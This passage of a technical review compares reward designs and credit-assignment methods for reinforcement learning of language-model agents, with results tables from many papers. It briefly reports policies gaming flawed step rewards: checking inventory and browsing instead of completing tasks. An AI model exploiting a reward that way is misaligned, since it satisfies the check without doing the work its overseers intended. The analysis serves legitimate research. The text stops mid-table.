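The model learned less on the harder games, but a completion reward still worked when the starting success rate was 3%. PPO compares each outcome with a predicted reward, so it doesn't need both successes and failures on the same task. It can learn from a success even if that was the only attempt.

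Training on the hardest version wasn't necessary, either. A model trained on 8 rooms with only 3 objects also solved 51% of the games with 8 rooms and 12 objects, while a model trained on the simplest version solved 27%. The easier training set was enough when it taught the skill the harder test required, which here seems to have been navigating many rooms.

The choice of algorithm mattered most when success was rare. The researchers compared PPO with RLOO, which does not use a prediction network. Like LOOP, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward.

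| Game | Model | Before | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 1.5B | 15% | 51% | 88% |
| 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps | 1.5B | 1% | 0% | 59% |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 7B | 65% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps | 7B | 28% | 47% | 72% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives PPO's score in the top row as 80%, apparently because the agent had fewer steps. On the longer game, the 1.5B model started from a 1% success rate with both algorithms, but it learned nothing with RLOO and a great deal with PPO. A task can therefore be too hard to learn from a correctness reward with one algorithm but not with another.

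Wang and Ammanabrolu tested reward density separately, on a different set of TextWorld games that a 7B model solved 29% of the time before training. The sparse version gave a reward only at the end, or about once every ten steps. The denser versions also rewarded intermediate steps towards the solution.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
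| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the sparse one by 17 points with PPO and 20 with RLOO. With 100 test games, the standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gains. They are much larger than those in STAR or CANOPY, and they occurred on games of moderate difficulty. At a success rate of 29%, more than nine in ten groups of 8 would contain both successes and failures if the games were equally hard. Under the easy-data explanation, a correctness reward should do well on such games, but it added only 12 points with PPO and 6 with RLOO.

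The experiment changed both reward density and credit assignment, and the placement of the rewards may matter as much as their number. The PPO version attached each reward to the end of the turn that earned it, which gave the policy better information about which actions had helped. A bonus added to the score of a whole rollout, as in InfoAgent, doesn't provide that information.

The middle row is also odd because PPO with a moderately dense reward did no better than the untrained model, even though a denser reward and a sparser one both helped. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead training, but unstable training could also explain the result. In their tuning experiments on a 1.5B model, changing only the penalty for drifting from the starting model moved PPO's success rate from 43% to 78%. A single run for each reward isn't enough to rule out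 this kind of instability.

### Programming tasks of different difficulty

Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained an 8B model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. They varied task difficulty but not the reward, which came only at the end of each rollout. The table groups tasks from one software project by the length of the correct patch and gives the average share of tests that the model's code passed.

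| Length of the correct patch | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 lines | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 9 to 31 lines | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| More than 31 lines | 1.8% | 9.6% |

The tasks with the longest patches improved most. When Wang and Ammanabrolu grouped tasks by the number of tests instead, those with the fewest tests gained 9.3 points, those in the middle 4.7 and those with the most 8.8. Structural difficulty didn't predict how much the model would improve. However, the evaluation used only 25 tasks, and a patch that passes half the tests gets half credit even if it doesn't fix the bug.

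A comparison of binary and partial-credit rewards would have been especially useful here. The untrained model passed about 4% of the tests on average, so it fully solved at most about 4% of the tasks. The researchers sampled 4 rollouts per task, so if the training tasks were like the test tasks, at most about 15% of the first groups would have contained both successes and failures under a binary reward.

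The length of the agent's attempts mattered more than the difficulty of the tasks. When Wang and Ammanabrolu limited the agent to 10 tool calls and a shorter context, its score stayed at 3% after training. Training raised the score from 4% to 18% with 25 calls, and from 4% to 22% with 40.

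## Tasks the model never solves

If auxiliary rewards are redundant on easy tasks, they should help most on tasks the policy never solves, where a correctness reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to press coloured buttons in the right order. When the code was green-blue-red, the starting policy got it right in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the policy never improved. Both codes take three presses, so they are equally hard in structure and differ only in how often the policy tries them.

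### A graph puzzle with no successes

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh tested several proposed remedies for zero rewards on a puzzle. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with several branches running out from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one branch. In the hard version, with 10 branches of length 10, the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded. A model that could follow any branch to its end would pick the right one a tenth of the time by luck, so this model apparently lacked even that skill.

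The researchers trained the model on the hard graphs with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. It used only the correctness reward.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the policy's chance of success.
- Progress rewards score each step by how much it changes another model's chance of success. The method adds this score to the advantage from the outcome reward.
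- Best-of-N fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one correct answer in N attempts, which should encourage varied answers.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO and progress rewards made each update about five times slower, so the researchers trained them for about five times as long, but they still failed.

The same methods all worked on graphs with 3 branches of length 3, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO on these graphs, so its step scores sped up training where the outcome reward already worked, but they did not help where it failed. The easy-data explanation predicts the opposite, that step scores help mainly where the outcome reward fails.

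Prakash and Buvanesh then trained on an equal mixture of the hard graphs and graphs with 5 branches of length 5. With Dr. GRPO and the correctness reward alone, the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard graphs. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill carried over from the easier task.

Other easy graphs did not help. When the added graphs had 2 branches of length 5, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. When they had 5 branches of length 2, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list without backtracking. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. An easier task helps only if the model can solve it and it requires the skill needed for the hard task.

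A developer may not know in advance which tasks meet that condition. Mixing the hard graphs with all three easier kinds in equal parts also worked, so including every available difficulty level may be a reasonable default.

The experiment tested only one small model on one puzzle, without tools. The researchers had to write their own versions of progress rewards and best-of-N fine-tuning. They deliberately left out SFT, although Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report in a blog post about the project that SFT on successful solutions helped on this puzzle too.

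### Where a step reward gets its information

VinePPO and progress rewards sound as if they should work without any successes, since they score individual steps. Their definitions show why they didn't.

To score a step, VinePPO pauses the rollout before and after it and samples several continuations from each point. Let V(s) be the average outcome reward of the continuations from situation s. The advantage of the step from s to s′ is

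A = V(s′) − V(s).

Prakash and Buvanesh used three continuations. If one of the three started before a step succeeds, and two of the three started after it succeed, the step's advantage is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If no continuation ever succeeds, every V is zero and so is every advantage. VinePPO can therefore identify which steps led to a success only if some continuations succeed.

Progress rewards use the same subtraction, but a separate model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The default prover takes the best of four attempts by the starting model. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so a success rate of 1% rises to about 4%, but a rate of zero stays at zero.

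Best-of-N fine-tuning still updates the model when every attempt fails, but it pushes the model away from all of them without a correct answer to push it towards. In tests on the graphs with 5 branches of length 5, which Dr. GRPO could solve, the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. A stronger penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

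A reward can distinguish between failures on an unsolved task if it uses information from outside the policy. This information can come from unit tests, a reference solution or a stored list of entities, such as the one used for InfoAgent's recall bonus.

Outside information isn't always enough. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried progress rewards with two stronger provers, the models that had learned to solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, then had a non-zero advantage, but the policy still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. The researchers think the provers behaved too differently from the policy for their scores to help.

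Noise may also have contributed. If a prover succeeds in 65% of continuations both before and after a useless step, two estimates of its success rate, each from three continuations, will still differ about two-thirds of the time. A high share of non-zero advantages therefore doesn't show that the scores were informative.

### Partial credit from unit tests

The clearest case of an auxiliary reward helping a model that starts with no successes comes from programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The model writes a program, for example one that accepts any tape containing a certain sequence of colours, in a language the researchers invented. The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts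 at each.

GRPO made no progress when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still writing almost no fully correct programs. After a switch from this reward to the first one, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit was therefore necessary in this experiment, but only early in training. Once it had brought the model close enough to a solution to succeed occasionally, the outcome reward was enough for the model to keep improving.

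The success rate at the switch matters, but the paper reports it as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. A rate of 0.01% would produce about one success every 13 steps, while a rate of 0.5% would produce about four per step. The long plateau could fit either figure.

These puzzles require a single program and no interaction with an environment. A program that solves only part of a puzzle can also pass some of its tests, but many agent tasks have no tests of this kind.

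### Credit for points in a reference solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, obtained partial credit from one reference solution per task. A language model first breaks the solution into "reasoning points", such as an intermediate result in a mathematics problem. During training, another model reads the rollout and counts how many of these points it has reached. If φ(s) is the count after situation s, a segment of the rollout that leads from s to s′ earns

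r = φ(s′) − φ(s).

A rollout that reaches the correct answer gets credit for every point, even those it skipped, so the policy can find a different route without losing reward. A failed rollout keeps the credit it earned, whereas potential-based shaping would remove it. The paper proves that this reward and the outcome reward have the same best policies if some policy can always reach the answer.

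The paper also has a theorem on why long tasks are hard to learn from outcome rewards. Suppose a task has n subproblems, the policy solves each with probability p, and it succeeds only if it solves them all. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average update from an outcome reward is proportional to n·pⁿ⁻¹, and its variance to n²·pⁿ⁻². The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average divided by the square root of the variance, is therefore proportional to p^(n/2).

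Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise, but the number needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio grows as 1/pⁿ. If p is 0.8, going from 8 subproblems to 24 multiplies that number by about 36. With partial credit for the whole rollout, the ratio falls only as 1/√n, so the same increase in subproblems multiplies the number of rollouts by 3. Giving credit for each segment works even better on most task structures. The theorem compares single updates for a fixed p, so it doesn't predict how a whole training run will go.

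Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems of a chosen length. Unlike the travel-planning and AppWorld experiments, this one varied both the difficulty and the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved after training on the same number of tokens. Both versions of point matching also included the outcome reward.

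| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Point matching, whole rollout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

This is good evidence for the easy-data explanation. Segment-level credit lowered accuracy by 3 points on the shortest problems, where the outcome reward already worked well, and raised it by 33 points on medium-length ones. Even the whole-rollout version, which credits steps no more precisely than InfoAgent's bonus did, raised accuracy on medium-length problems by 25 points. The gains were smaller on the longest problems, where segment-level credit added 10 points and whole-rollout credit added nothing.

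The starting success rate doesn't fully predict these results. It was 5.6% for both 16 and 24 operations, yet training went very differently. If the problems were equally difficult, 60% of the first groups of 16 attempts would have contained both successes and failures, so the outcome reward should have provided a training signal. One possible reason is that many early successes were lucky guesses, since the answers in the paper's examples are small whole numbers, and reinforcing guesses doesn't teach the model to do the calculation.

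The gain also depended on details of the training method and on the kind of partial credit. On the longest problems, accuracy fell from 19.1% to 7.1% when the researchers divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. It fell to 6.3% when they removed the outcome reward. A team that added point matching to standard GRPO might have concluded that partial credit doesn't help. A reward for segments that a language model judged to be logically correct did worse than the outcome reward at all three lengths.

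The starting success rate was above zero on all of these problem sets. For a harder test, the team used mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. The model could probably still solve some of them occasionally, because a problem with a 1% success rate has an 85% chance of producing 16 failures in a row. The model's average success rate was 0.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and it rounded to zero at three decimal places with half that limit.

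The team trained with the shorter limit and tested with about 16,000 tokens. GRPO with an outcome reward left the success rate at 0.4%, while point matching raised it to 3.5%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. Partial credit can therefore help a model learn even when it almost never succeeds at first, but the model still failed most of these problems.

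### Two methods whose tasks had successes

Researchers have also proposed hindsight policy optimization and progressive reward shaping as remedies for sparse rewards, but tested both on tasks the starting models could sometimes solve.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced hindsight policy optimization (HPO), which scores each step by comparing it with steps from successful rollouts. An embedding model turns each step and its context into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings get similar numbers. A step scores well if steps like it are more common in successful rollouts than under the current policy. HPO then combines this score with the usual outcome advantage, giving the outcome twice as much weight.

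The online version uses successes from the current rollouts, so it has the same problem as VinePPO when there are none. The offline version uses eight stored successes per question, so it can still score steps when every rollout in a group fails. However, Jiang and colleagues describe collecting these successes by sampling from the initial policy, so that policy must answer a question correctly at least occasionally for the method to help.

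The table gives success rates on seven search benchmarks combined and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items.

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | Online HPO | Offline HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B | 9.9 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search, 7B | 17.0 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, 3B | 14 | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| TextCraft, 7B | 42 | 87 | 93 | 93 |

HPO outperformed GRPO in every case, including for models that began with a 42% success rate. Stored successes helped only the 3B models, though the differences are small. Those models probably had more groups in which no attempt succeeded. Each method's result comes from the checkpoint with the best test score, which probably inflates all the results.

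*Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces progressive reward shaping, which rewards an agent in stages. The agent first earns reward for tool calls and answers that the software can parse, plus a small amount for correct formatting. It can earn reward for the answer itself only if everything parses. For short answers, that reward includes partial credit for words that overlap with the reference answer.

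On the seven search benchmarks, this raised exact-match accuracy from 33.9% with a binary reward to 34.8% for a 3B model, and from 38.6% to 39.0% for a 7B model. Before training, the models scored 9.6% and 32.1%. On a travel company's customer-service questions, a 14B model's score rose from 72.6% to 73.0%, compared with 59.0% before training. This last comparison contains an error, because the paper reports gains of at least 1.7 points on every type of question, which can't average to 0.4 points.

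With the binary reward, about 60% of the customer-service groups gave no training signal. The staged reward greatly reduced this share, but the reported average accuracy barely changed. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a similar result for household tasks in ALFWorld. Its fallback reward gives failed groups a signal based on how much the agent explored. During training, the share of groups with only zero scores fell from 92.0% to 43.6% with this reward and from 92.1% to 74.1% without it. But at two of the reward sizes tested, final success was 78.3% and 83.6%, below the 86.7% reported without the reward.

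### Whether easier tasks can replace extra rewards

Easier tasks and auxiliary rewards can both lead a policy to its first successes, after which it can learn from the outcome reward. To that extent they are substitutes. Which works better seems to depend on whether the easier tasks teach the missing skill and whether the auxiliary reward contains useful outside information.

The star-graph results favour adding easier tasks over adding auxiliary rewards. Training directly on graphs with 5 branches of length 5 gave the model most of the skill it needed, but the policy learned nothing when a model with that skill scored its steps on the hard graphs. Similarly, partial credit did not fix STAR's training run on hard travel requests alone, but adding easier requests did.

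Fu and colleagues' results on mathematics problems suggest the opposite. They compared point matching with POPE, which makes a problem easier by putting the beginning of the reference solution in the prompt. Both methods used the same solutions, and point matching reached a success rate of 3.5%, compared with 1.2% for POPE. But the team had kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve when given ten paragraphs of the solution, and their version of POPE gave it just one. A longer hint might have closed the gap.

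Developers can also tailor the hint to the model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes choosing how much of the solution to reveal so that the policy reaches a target success rate, which makes many otherwise unsolved problems learnable. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), hints are worth using after a group of attempts has failed if they raise the success rate, because the same number of attempts is then more likely to produce a success. When the policy never succeeds without help, any hint that sometimes works meets this condition.

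The star graphs would allow a fairer comparison, because a checker could rank failed attempts without a prover by rewarding the share of the correct path that the model writes before its first mistake. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward. Their experiment shows that step rewards estimated from later successes can't replace easier data, but it doesn't show whether partial credit based on a known answer could.

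## Rewarding individual steps instead of whole attempts

Zhang and colleagues first suggested that InfoAgent's recall bonus may have failed because it rewarded whole rollouts instead of the steps that earned it. If so, rewarding individual steps should help even on fairly easy questions. If the bonus instead failed because easy data made it redundant, rewarding individual steps should also become less useful as the policy's success rate rises.

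### A search with one good step

Suppose an agent attempts the baseball question, which depends on two entities, the county and the pitcher, in three steps. The agent searches for the county and finds Arlington, uses the saves record to identify Roy Face, and then gives a wrong answer. The other three rollouts in its group also take three steps and answer wrongly, but they find neither entity.

With a whole-rollout recall bonus, GRPO gives every token in the first rollout an advantage of +1.73. A step-level version could score each step by the share of entities it newly found, subtract the mean of all twelve step scores in the group, and divide by their standard deviation.

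| Step | Whole-rollout bonus | Step-level bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Search that finds Arlington | +1.73 | +3.32 |
| Detour to Roy Face | +1.73 | −0.30 |
| Wrong answer | +1.73 | −0.30 |

Both versions use the same information, but the first makes the detour and the wrong answer more likely. Some of this error averages out over many groups, because detours also occur in rollouts with low recall. Step-level scores can also mislead, because a search that finds no entity gets −0.30 even if it turns up the clue needed for the next search.

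The most direct way to measure a step's contribution is to try several alternatives at every step and see how each turns out. *MT-GRPO* does this, but *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) acknowledges that the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With 8 samples per turn, a four-turn task would need 512 rollouts. Most methods therefore use an estimate that takes less compute.

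### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which reuses the rollouts that GRPO has already sampled. Agents often return to the same room or web page, so a group usually contains several actions taken from the same state. GiGPO collects these actions and compares what followed each one:

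1. For each action, compute the discounted return, which for a pass-or-fail task is the final reward multiplied by γ once for every remaining step.
2. Subtract the average return of all the actions taken from that state, and optionally divide by the standard deviation.
3. Add the result, with a chosen weight, to the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout.

In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, then opens the first item and buys it, which is the correct choice. Another agent goes to the next page and eventually fails. If γ is 0.95 and the successful agent buys the item right after opening it, the returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The ranking is right, but opening the wrong item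 still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld's household tasks and more than 9% on WebShop, with almost no extra computing time. GiGPO uses no information about progress beyond the outcomes that GRPO also uses, so its gains are good evidence that credit assignment matters, although its discounting also favors short solutions.

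Because of that preference, GiGPO can learn from easy tasks even when every rollout in a group succeeds. GRPO gets no signal from such a group, but GiGPO can still favour actions that led to success sooner. When every rollout fails, all the returns are zero, so GiGPO gets no signal either unless the environment also gives intermediate rewards.

GiGPO is less suited to the kind of search InfoAgent does. *KnowGPO* (2026) points out that identical states rarely recur in deep search because both the retrieved text and the agent's earlier reasoning vary. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes an alternative, IGPO, which rewards each turn for raising the model's own log-probability of the correct answer. IGPO doesn't need repeated states, but long and noisy search results can distort that probability.

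### Testing a suspected turning point

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) present a method called ProVer in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. It applies to groups of 8 rollouts in which one, two or three succeed. A language model compares the shortest successful rollout with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. ProVer then tests that choice.

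ProVer then estimates the value of those turns much as VinePPO does for single steps. It runs eight continuations from just before the turns and eight from just after, and compares their success rates. It adds the estimate to the advantage of the tokens in those turns only if the estimate is positive.

The table gives success rates after 100 training steps. The middle column is a control in which GRPO received about as many additional rollouts as ProVer used for its tests.

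| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with more rollouts | ProVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ALFWorld | 84.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 |
| 2B, WebShop | 42.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| 2B, search questions | 35.6 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 93.8 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| 4B, WebShop | 45.7 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| 4B, search questions | 40.9 | 41.2 | 47.0 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, ProVer beat GRPO by 5.4 percentage points with the 2B model and 4.3 with the 4B model, relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. The control also makes it less likely that GRPO scored lower because it had too few attempts, though it raised the group size only from 8 to at most 12. The scores are averages of three evaluations, which don't account for differences between training runs.

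When Jung and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a random choice of turns, the 4B model averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for plain GRPO and 64.4% for ProVer. On search questions, random turns received a bonus 19.5% of the time, while the judge's choices received one 62.5% of the time, so the random version also gave out less credit. The comparison still shows that choosing the right turns mattered.

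Estimates from eight continuations are noisy. If the policy has a 50% chance of success both before and after a useless set of turns, the estimate will still be positive about 40% of the time. Because ProVer discards negative estimates, such turns receive an average bonus of about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### Asking whether each step made progress

In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to evaluate every step instead of running continuations. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Given the task, a log of the rollout and whether the rollout succeeded, Jev estimates the probability that each step made progress.

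If p is that probability for one step, the step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. DM-PRM adds c, multiplied by a weight, to the advantage from GRPO or another method. The credit still works when every rollout fails, which happened in 9 of the 16 groups in the first ALFWorld iteration and 14 of the 16 on WebShop.

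With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms seen during training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. These are averages over three training runs per method. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring the steps took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run.

Fan and colleagues had to change the formula to get the WebShop result. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. With the original formula, the policy learned to keep browsing and buy less. They fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

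They also replaced Jev with a simple rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The policy had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Crediting individual steps can therefore produce worse results than giving no step credit.

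DM-PRM both adds information and assigns it to individual steps. Fan and colleagues did not test a version that averaged Jev's scores over each rollout, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better credit assignment.

### Estimating which facts were useful

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which estimates the value of a search from the facts it supplied. After a search, the agent records useful facts as short statements, such as "Bill Dailey – born in – Arlington". The training method clusters statements with the same meaning and compares the success of rollouts that contain them with that of all rollouts in the group.

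If N rollouts contain a fact and S of them succeed, its utility is

(S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − the group's success rate.

The added constants limit how much one lucky success can raise a fact's utility. Suppose two of six rollouts succeed, and both contain a fact that also appears in one failure. That fact's utility is 2.5/4 − 2/6, or about +0.29. A fact that appears in three failures and no successes gets about −0.21.

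FactAgent sums the utilities of the facts recorded so far and limits the total to between −1 and 1. The reward for recording a new fact is the change in this total. The recording step gets 80% of that reward, and the search that found the fact gets 20%. FactAgent then adds half of each step's reward to that step's GRPO advantage.

A 7B model averaged 51.2% accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks with these rewards and 40.5% with the outcome reward alone. When the recording step kept all the credit, accuracy was 45.4%. Both versions used the same fact utilities, so the 5.8-point difference supports the idea that credit must reach the search. However, the result is also sensitive to the weight of the step rewards. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered accuracy to 45.2%.

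Part of the total gain may come from fixing a problem that FactAgent's design created. Each search result replaces the previous one in the agent's context, so the agent has to learn to record facts before they disappear. When trained with the outcome reward alone, it showed no clear improvement at recording facts. It scored 40.5%, below the 43.2% of Search-R1, which was trained from the same base model.

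The researchers also compared FactAgent with E-GRPO, which applies its entity bonus to the whole rollout. E-GRPO averaged 45.8%, 5.4 points less than FactAgent. Huang and colleagues gained only 1.7 F1 points by switching from whole-rollout to search-level credit.

The formula gives mildly misleading step rewards on questions that the policy always solves. If every rollout succeeds, each fact has a utility of −0.5/(N + 1), so the reward slightly discourages recording any facts. If every rollout fails, each fact has a positive utility, and the rarest facts get the most credit.

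### Whether easier tasks gain less

FactAgent's results by benchmark allow a first check. The first three benchmarks usually need one search and the other four need several.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward only | With step rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 46.3 | +9.2 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 69.4 | +10.6 |
| PopQA | 41.2 | 46.7 | +5.5 |
| HotpotQA | 37.7 | 44.6 | +6.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.6 | 51.5 | +19.9 |
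| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 19.4 | +8.8 |
| Bamboogle | 36.8 | 44.0 | +7.2 |

Weighted by the number of questions, the gain was 8.0 points on single-hop benchmarks and 14.4 on multi-hop ones. The multi-hop gain is larger only because of 2WikiMultiHopQA, and without that benchmark it is 7.4 points. The difference is therefore weak support for the easy-data explanation. TriviaQA had the highest accuracy before the step rewards and still had the largest single-hop gain, which also seems to count against that explanation. Both models trained on the same mixture, so these test results can't show whether training-set difficulty matters.

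Fan and colleagues report ALFWorld results for six kinds of household task. The table gives success rates in familiar rooms, ordered by how well GRPO did.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | DM-PRM added to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 13.4 | 78.6 | 90.5 | 97.6 |
| Clean an object and put it away | 6.7 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Heat an object and put it away | 0.0 | 74.7 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
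| Cool an object and put it away | 5.6 | 61.4 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 8.3 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 66.7 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 5.9 | 38.2 | 57.8 | 91.2 |

Each method gained most on a task that GRPO had learned poorly. GiGPO added 32 points on the two-object task, and DM-PRM added 53 on the lamp task. On the simplest task, GiGPO added 12 points and DM-PRM added 19.

These numbers exaggerate the pattern, because a task that GRPO already solves 78.6% of the time has only 21.4 points left to gain. DM-PRM eliminated 89% of GRPO's failures on that task but only 34% on the two-object task. Chance also contributes, since any other method tends to show a larger gain on a task where GRPO did badly by chance. The untrained model solved only 0% to 13% of the tasks of each kind, so the table doesn't show what step credit does when the policy often succeeds from the start.

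Stronger base models come closer to meeting that condition. Fan et al. and Jung et al. both compared GiGPO with GRPO, using different models. The ALFWorld figures are for new rooms.

| Base model | ALFWorld, GRPO | Gain from GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | Gain from GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.7 | +22.9 | 59.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1 | +1.7 | 42.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 | +3.2 | 45.7 | −4.8 |

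On ALFWorld, the gain from GiGPO was much smaller for the newer models, which GRPO alone trained to a high success rate. The easy-data explanation predicts this. But the gain also shrank on WebShop, where the newer models succeeded less often than the old one. The two teams used different software and training lengths, which may explain part of the change. On Jung and colleagues' search questions, GiGPO added less than a point for either model, which fits the concern that states rarely recur in search.

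ProVer's gain on ALFWorld also fell, from 6.7 points for the 2B model to 4.5 for the 4B model, but its gain on search questions rose from 4.2 to 6.1. ProVer leaves groups with at least four successes unchanged, so it gets closer to ordinary GRPO as the policy improves, and its results don't directly test step credit on easy tasks. The size of the rollout control suggests that ProVer tested a set of turns in about 20% of the 2B model's ALFWorld groups and only 5% of the 4B model's.

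A whole-rollout score can also help if it contains useful information. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate entire rollouts and added 0.3 times its rating to the correctness reward. Accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a web-navigation benchmark, rose by 3.1 points on easy questions, 1.0 on medium ones and 1.6 on hard ones. On GAIA, it rose by 10.3 points at the easiest level, fell by 5.7 at the middle level and rose by 16.7 at the hardest. The 16.7-point rise probably amounts to two questions. Gains did not grow steadily with difficulty on either benchmark.

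*Nanbeige4.2-3B* combined step rewards with deliberately easy tasks, but its developers report no run without the step rewards, so the results can't show whether those rewards helped. During training, the score on the developers' own validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0, and the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%. The outcome reward alone might have produced both changes, since it also discourages errors that cause failure.

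### Task difficulty and the quality of the step scores

Difficulty can also affect the model that supplies the step scores, if that model learns from the policy's rollouts. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a judge together. The judge rates each step three times as +1 or −1. The step's reward is the average of these ratings plus the outcome, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The method then compares steps at the same position in different rollouts of the task.

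For each rating, the judge receives a reward equal to the rating times the step's reward. Suppose it rates a step in a failed rollout three times, giving +1, +1 and −1. The step's reward is the outcome reward of −1 plus the average rating of 1/3, which equals −2/3. Each positive rating therefore earns −2/3 and the negative one earns +2/3, so the update pushes the judge towards a negative rating. In a successful rollout, the same ratings would give the step a reward of 4/3 and push the judge towards a positive rating.

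The judge therefore learns to rate every step as bad if the policy always fails, and as good if it always succeeds. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the training objective gives almost no weight to recognising good steps as the failure rate approaches 100%, or to recognising bad steps as the success rate approaches 100%. Easy data can thus make step rewards less useful both by degrading the judge and by giving the policy enough successes to learn without them.

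To avoid both extremes, RLAnything rewrites tasks that the policy solves more than 80% or less than 20% of the time. For example, it made a household task harder by replacing the target object with one that appears less often. It keeps a new version only if the success rate moves in the intended direction and stays within the limits.

The table shows how adding each part of the system affects results on ALFWorld. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with a stronger model about whether a step was good.

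| Training method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
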